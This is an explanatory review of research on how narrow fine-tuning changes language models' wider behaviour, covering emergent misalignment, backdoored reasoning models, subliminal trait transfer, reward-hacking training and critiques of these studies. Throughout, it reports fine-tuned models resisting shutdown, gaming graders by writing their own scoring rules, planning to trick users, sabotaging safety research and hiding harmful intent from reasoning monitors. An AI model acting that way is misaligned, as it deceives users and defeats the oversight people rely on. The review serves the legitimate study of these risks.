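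The most serious criticism of *Consciousness Cluster* is that the model's preferences follow from its claim to be conscious. One commenter on LessWrong asked the original GPT-4.1 to rate how good or bad different things would be for a "conscious AI". It gave moral consideration +5, permanent deletion −4 and monitoring of its reasoning −2. The ratings correlated with the study's results at r = 0.77. On this view, GPT-4.1 already associated these preferences with conscious AI, and the fine-tuning only trained it to claim to be conscious. The commenter called the experiment low-effort because it used one prompt and one set of answers. Taken at face value, though, the correlation accounts for about 59% of the variation between preferences.

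Chua agreed that most of the preferences were predictable and probably came from GPT-4.1's pretraining text. By "new preferences" he meant only ones that the original model had not expressed. He was interested in where the prediction fails. For example, Claude Opus 4.0 talks less about autonomy than the fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Many conscious machines in fiction turn on people, but GPT-4.1 acted like a conscious AI that was kind to them, and Chua did not know why. The commenter replied that models also differ when simply asked how to treat a conscious AI, so these differences need no special explanation.

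The commenter is probably right about where most of the preferences come from. That makes the result less surprising, but no less relevant to a company deciding what its model should say about itself. The commenter's explanation may even help the company, which could first ask the model about conscious AIs to get a rough forecast of the side effects.

Another commenter suspected that the effect came from unnatural training text. The 600 answers did not sound like GPT-4.1's own writing, and training on such text might change a model in ways that natural text would not. Chua first pointed to the toaster version, whose training answers were just as unnatural. He then repeated the experiment with answers the model had written itself, keeping the number of examples and the settings the same. The effect became stronger, which rules out unnatural text as the cause. Chua suspects it grew because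 the model's own answers were longer and discussed consciousness more, so the result does not show that natural text has a stronger effect in itself.

The same commenter raised two points that the rerun does not address. The error bars did not include the variation from repeating the same test on the same model. And in the tests of what models do, rather than what they say, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no effect on most of the questions about safety research. Chua replied that experiments of this kind usually give weaker results on Qwen and DeepSeek models. He had considered the larger Kimi model, but worried that training it on short conversations would damage its reasoning. The evidence that fine-tuning changes actions therefore comes mainly from GPT-4.1.

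Chua also suggested running the experiment in reverse, by training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and checking whether it starts to say that it is conscious.

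## How narrow training changes a model's wider behaviour

The consciousness experiment belongs to a line of work that began at Truthful AI a year earlier, on how narrow training examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects they never mention. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley's team, which did not include Chua, named in February 2025. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that users had not requested, and not to disclose the flaws. On unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave malicious advice or suggested that AI should enslave humans. It gave bad answers to questions on these subjects 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on flawed code that users had requested, for example for a computer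 security class, mostly did not either. *Nature* published a version of the team's paper in 2026. How the behaviour spreads from one task to others remains unclear, according to Nature Asia (2026).

### Reasoning models and backdoors

A model that reasons before answering might detect and correct its own harmful advice. *Thought Crime* (June 2025), which Chua led with Betley, Taylor and Evans as co-authors, tested this, mainly on Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open reasoning model. The researchers wrote three sets of subtly harmful advice, on medicine, law and security. They switched the model's reasoning off while fine-tuning it on this advice and switched it back on for testing. The fine-tuning therefore gave the model no examples of malicious reasoning to imitate in the tests.

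Reasoning did not prevent the problem. The model gave false or deceptive answers, expressed a wish for tyrannical control and resisted being shut down. Sometimes its chain of thought contained a plan to trick the user. At other times it contained an innocent-sounding argument, such as one that a dangerous dose of sleeping pills was safe. A second model monitoring the reasoning often missed these latter cases because nothing in the text looked malicious. GPT-3.5 had produced similar arguments when a hint swayed its answer, but here acting on the conclusion could injure someone.

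Other laboratories also found that a model's reasoning sometimes reveals its misalignment. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes an OpenAI model writing that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". An Anthropic model reasoned that its real goal was reward, and that it should claim to be a helpful assistant because people would dislike that goal.

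Chua's team also trained models with a backdoor, so that they gave harmful advice only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Without the trigger, these models seemed normal and would pass an ordinary safety test. With it, their reasoning often mentioned the trigger and described its effect, although no training example had explained it. This resembles the earlier finding that models can describe habits they picked up in training. In a follow-up post, *Backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning models*, the backdoored models still presented themselves as helpful and reasoned that the user wanted the harmful choice. Because they did not announce a bad persona, a monitor that looks only for declarations of bad intent would miss this behaviour.

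### Traits passed on through numbers

The harmful advice in *Thought Crime* was visible in the training data, so a developer could try to filter it out. *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) describes how a trait can pass from one model to another through data that contains nothing a filter would catch. Chua was the third of eight authors, after Alex Cloud and Minh Le.

In the main experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They discarded any reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal. Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM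 traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student come from the same original model. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers contain no hidden reference to owls. Models from OpenAI and Meta learned from similar text, so if certain numbers were associated with owls, both should pick up the association. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so the frequency of particular numbers is not enough to explain it.

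The paper includes a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that both models begin with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that the teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, towards liking owls. Its output on some unrelated input changes by about JΔ_T, where J is a matrix that gives the output's sensitivity to each parameter. The student, still at the starting point, then takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. With η as a positive constant that sets the step size, that step is

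Δ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔ_T

and its overlap with the teacher's step is

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. To a first approximation, the step increases the student's preference for owls or leaves it unchanged. If the student starts from different parameters, the two models have different matrices, so the overlap is no longer a squared length and can be negative.

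The theorem's assumptions are much simpler than real fine-tuning, which takes many steps and uses sampled, filtered text. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the theorem a local result, which does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. The overlap can also be close to zero. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that when the student sees only a few of the teacher's outputs, most of the teacher's change may be invisible to it.

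In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested many training steps on a small network from the original paper. The network has ten outputs for handwritten digits and three that mean nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, against about 10% by chance. In 78% of its training steps, the update overlapped slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition. When they removed this overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. The theorem's mechanism can therefore last through a whole training run, at least in a very small network.

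*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account for language models. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal state in a nearly constant direction, much as a steering vector would, and the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers cancelled that direction in the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers it produced transmitted almost none of the preference. For four of 16 animals, adding the direction to an untrained model did not change its stated favourite, and none of these four preferences passed to a student. On this account, the models must match because the same preference affects different models' numbers in different ways.

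It is less certain how easily this could happen outside a laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. In open models, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The original rate was 8.9%.

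These results make accidental transmission look less likely, but calling the effect an artifact goes too far. The digit network shows a similar effect without LoRA, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes GPT-4.1, the model in the main experiment. The need for large amounts of data may not offer much protection either. Published demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, but Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, trace this mostly to noise. A student is normally trained only on the numbers sampled from the teacher. When the researchers instead trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a few hundred examples were enough to recover the teacher's steering vector almost exactly. They trained only a steering vector, not a whole model, but the result suggests that companies should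 be more careful when they train one model on another's probabilities.

A teacher model may not be necessary. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on truly random numbers and changed their stated favourite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the training. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs of the same design.

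*Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The journal version acknowledges that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further research. Evans gives a possible real-world example, in which one Gemini model's tendency to deny that the year was 2026 passed to another despite filtering. Because the two models had been trained separately, he suspects that subtle clues in the text caused this, rather than the mechanism in the paper. Either cause would be a problem for developers who rely on filters.

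### Harmless examples with harmful effects

Until then, emergent misalignment had come from training on examples of bad behaviour. *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), led by Taylor with Chua as second of five authors, used examples of cheating that hurt nobody. The researchers collected more than a thousand short tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, in which the model could exploit the user's planned grading method. For example, if the user planned to count keywords, the answer might consist almost entirely of those keywords. As a control, the researchers trained other models on ordinary answers to the same requests.

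The models trained on these exploits also exploited new tasks. They preferred graders who knew less, and when they could write their own scoring rule, they wrote one that gave them the highest score. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid shutdown. Taylor, Chua and their co-authors called the evidence preliminary because the models had learned by imitating written examples, whereas real reward hacking usually develops during reinforcement learning, when a model tries cheating and is rewarded for it.

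*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), led by Betley with Chua as fourth of seven authors, used training data with no cheating in it. The researchers found the first result by accident. After training on about 200 examples of outdated bird names, a model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. It named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and sometimes expressed the period's views about women. The effect did not appear in every model. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on biographical details that together matched Adolf Hitler, and the model took on his identity and politics. Each detail was harmless on its own, so a filter that checks examples one at a time would not flag any of them.

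The paper also introduces inductive backdoors, in which the training data contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. One model learned the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from the model's earlier training. Evans agrees that the Hitler experiment was contrived and says it is unclear whether anything similar would arise by accident.

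### Do these studies read too much into the models?

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that research describing models in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, often claims more than its evidence supports. They say researchers often leave simpler explanations untested. For example, fine-tuning on any unusual data might weaken a model's safety training without giving it a malicious character. They do not reject the findings or the use of human terms.

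Many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 test questions, and some use fewer than ten. A language model usually grades the answers, and Gupta and colleagues list Chua's paper *Thought Crime* among the studies whose grading instructions contain leading phrases like "I am worried it might be harmful". When they graded one set of answers in several ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Small differences between studies may therefore come from differences in grading.

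They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in subjects such as films and food, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. They treat this rate as a baseline that studies should subtract. Evans suggests that the data may imply a bad persona, because a character who wants to be unhelpful would recommend terrible films. If Evans is right, subtracting the rate would remove part of the effect under study. The controls in *School of Reward Hacks* avoid this dispute because they keep the requests the same and change only whether the answer cheats.

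The best way to answer the criticism that the experiment is artificial is to repeat it under more realistic conditions. Anthropic trained a Claude model with its usual reinforcement learning for coding, but included some tasks that the model could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When Anthropic used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. This result is based on the model's actions, so it depends less on how someone grades a conversation.

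Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently replicated the finding on Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to, which suggests that coding practice alone did not cause the rise. The set-up was still artificial, since the prompt hinted at the available cheats and another model judged the results.

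These replications support the claim that narrow training has broad effects, but they give less support to the idea that the model takes on a consistent evil character. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most could also no longer recognise their own writing better than chance. The researchers conclude that the training destabilises the model's usual character rather than replacing it with a consistent evil one.

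### Remedies that leave triggers behind

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. Evans was a co-author, but Chua was not.

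To test the effect of diluting harmful training data, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In a second test, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that was 20% insecure code. It gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time on the standard questions, but 31.2% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled its training code.

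Later training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour left a similar weakness. After inoculation prompting, instructions worded like the original prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers or when the examples included reasoning, which is closer to how companies use the method. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies worthwhile, because these often eliminate misalignment in ordinary conversations and reduce it elsewhere.

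The result is much like the backdoors in *Thought Crime*, except that nobody chose the trigger. The trigger is therefore harder to find, since a tester has no reason to ask about fishing trips. Evans would prefer to detect misalignment by examining a model's internals, but he thinks current methods do not work well enough, so he recommends testing models in a very wide range of situations.

Tagade and colleagues tried another remedy based on Chua's later work. They took questions from the *Consciousness Cluster* training set, had a model answer them about itself, and mixed the answers into the harmful training data. In GPT-4.1, this reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary good examples did. Combined with inoculation prompting, it also reduced the misalignment that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger.
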